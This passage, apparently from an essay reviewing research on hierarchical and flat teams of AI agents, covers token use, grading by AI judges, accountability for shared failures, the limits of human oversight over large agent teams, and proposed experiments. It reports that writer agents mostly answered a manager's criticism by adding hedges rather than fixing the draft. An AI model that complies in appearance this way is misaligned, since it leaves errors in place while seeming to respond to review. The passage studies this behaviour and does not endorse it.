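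Agachan and colleagues' hierarchical teams used 50% more tokens than their flat teams, while Wang and colleagues' hierarchical teams used fewer than the flat teams in every comparison. The flat team won most comparisons in the first study and the hierarchical team won most in the second, so the better team in both usually talked less. Perhaps long exchanges do harm whether a manager orders them or peers drift into them, and neither result is mainly about authority. This can't be the whole explanation, because single agents used the fewest tokens in the second study and usually scored lower than the hierarchical teams.

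The grading method could also explain why the results differ. The two studies whose results most favor less authority, by Agachan and colleagues and by Dochkina, relied on AI judges, which may favor confident prose or long answers more than a reader would. Wang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used answer keys and completed tasks, which are less affected by style and length. They found a large advantage for hierarchy in one case and little difference between an orchestrator and peers in the other.

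### Who answers for shared work

Suppose a shop's new payment page charges the wrong sales tax. One AI agent looked up an outdated rate, a second put it into the code, and a third approved the page. A good log shows what each agent did, but not which contribution mattered most. The third agent may have been able to catch the mistake, or it may have had no way to know the current rate.

The owner of a team of AI agents can change one agent's contribution and run the job again, which is rarely possible with people. Pavlova and Tanaka did this in a game with eight agents and the German flag. They gave one agent at a time a more informative piece and repeated the same schedule of conversations. Improving one particular agent's piece helped most, and in one pair of games it raised accuracy from 25 to 100 percent. Two other agents had started with the same piece as that agent, but they were in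 a worse position to spread what they learned.

An agent's share in a failure can therefore depend on when it spoke as well as what it knew. The method also becomes less useful as teams grow. Correcting an eighth of the agents improved accuracy by 40 percent in teams of eight but only about 17 percent in teams of 128. In a very large team, possibly no single agent could have been corrected to prevent the failure.

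Naming one accountable agent, as IMACS allows, at least gives the owner a place to start when something goes wrong. Officials usually also face the threat of punishment, but the owner can't fine an AI agent.

Agachan and colleagues note that writers in the laptop experiment would have faced no penalty for ignoring the manager. The writers usually made some change anyway, so AI agents evidently don't need the threat of a penalty to comply. But accountability is meant to make agents careful, and these writers mostly complied by adding qualifications and leaving the rest of the draft unchanged.

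Calling an AI agent accountable means less than calling an official accountable. The label helps the owner correct the team, but it doesn't deter mistakes or compensate anyone for them. An overcharged customer, for example, needs a refund from the shop, and only a person or a company can be made to pay it.

The arrangement described in Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* fits a single line of authority. Each agent owns a clear task, while people set the goals and review the output. That works for a handful of agents. Nobody can read everything that 999 agents produce, so a person who answers for a team of that size has to choose the tests the work must pass, limit what the agents can do, and accept the consequences if those precautions turn out to be inadequate.

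### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies switches the three jobs of a hierarchy on and off separately. A better experiment would give each job two versions:

- **Dividing:** an orchestrator assigns tasks, or workers claim them from a shared list.
- **Checking:** a manager can require a revision, or a colleague can only suggest one.
- **Settling disputes:** an orchestrator chooses between conflicting answers, or the team votes.

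Combining these gives eight kinds of team. All eight should get the same information and the same total number of tokens, and a single agent should get that whole token budget for comparison. The jobs should include some that divide easily and some that must be done in order. Hidden tests could grade the software, and people who don't know which team wrote each report could grade the reports. Running the whole experiment once with a strong model and once with a weak one would show whether weaker models need more direction.

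A simpler experiment could isolate the effect of authority. Researchers would take several hundred first drafts, plant a factual error in half of them, and give the writer the same criticism signed either "your manager" or "a colleague". If the writer hedges more when the manager signs, authority is the cause. If both signatures have the same effect, the cause is revision itself. A third version could attach a failed test to the criticism, to see whether evidence leads the writer to correct the error instead of softening the sentence around it.

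The sample would have to be larger than in most of this research. With 43 pairs of reports, Agachan and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many pairs, about 170 per comparison. At their cost of about $48 for 86 reports, those pairs would cost roughly $190, so human graders would probably be the main expense.
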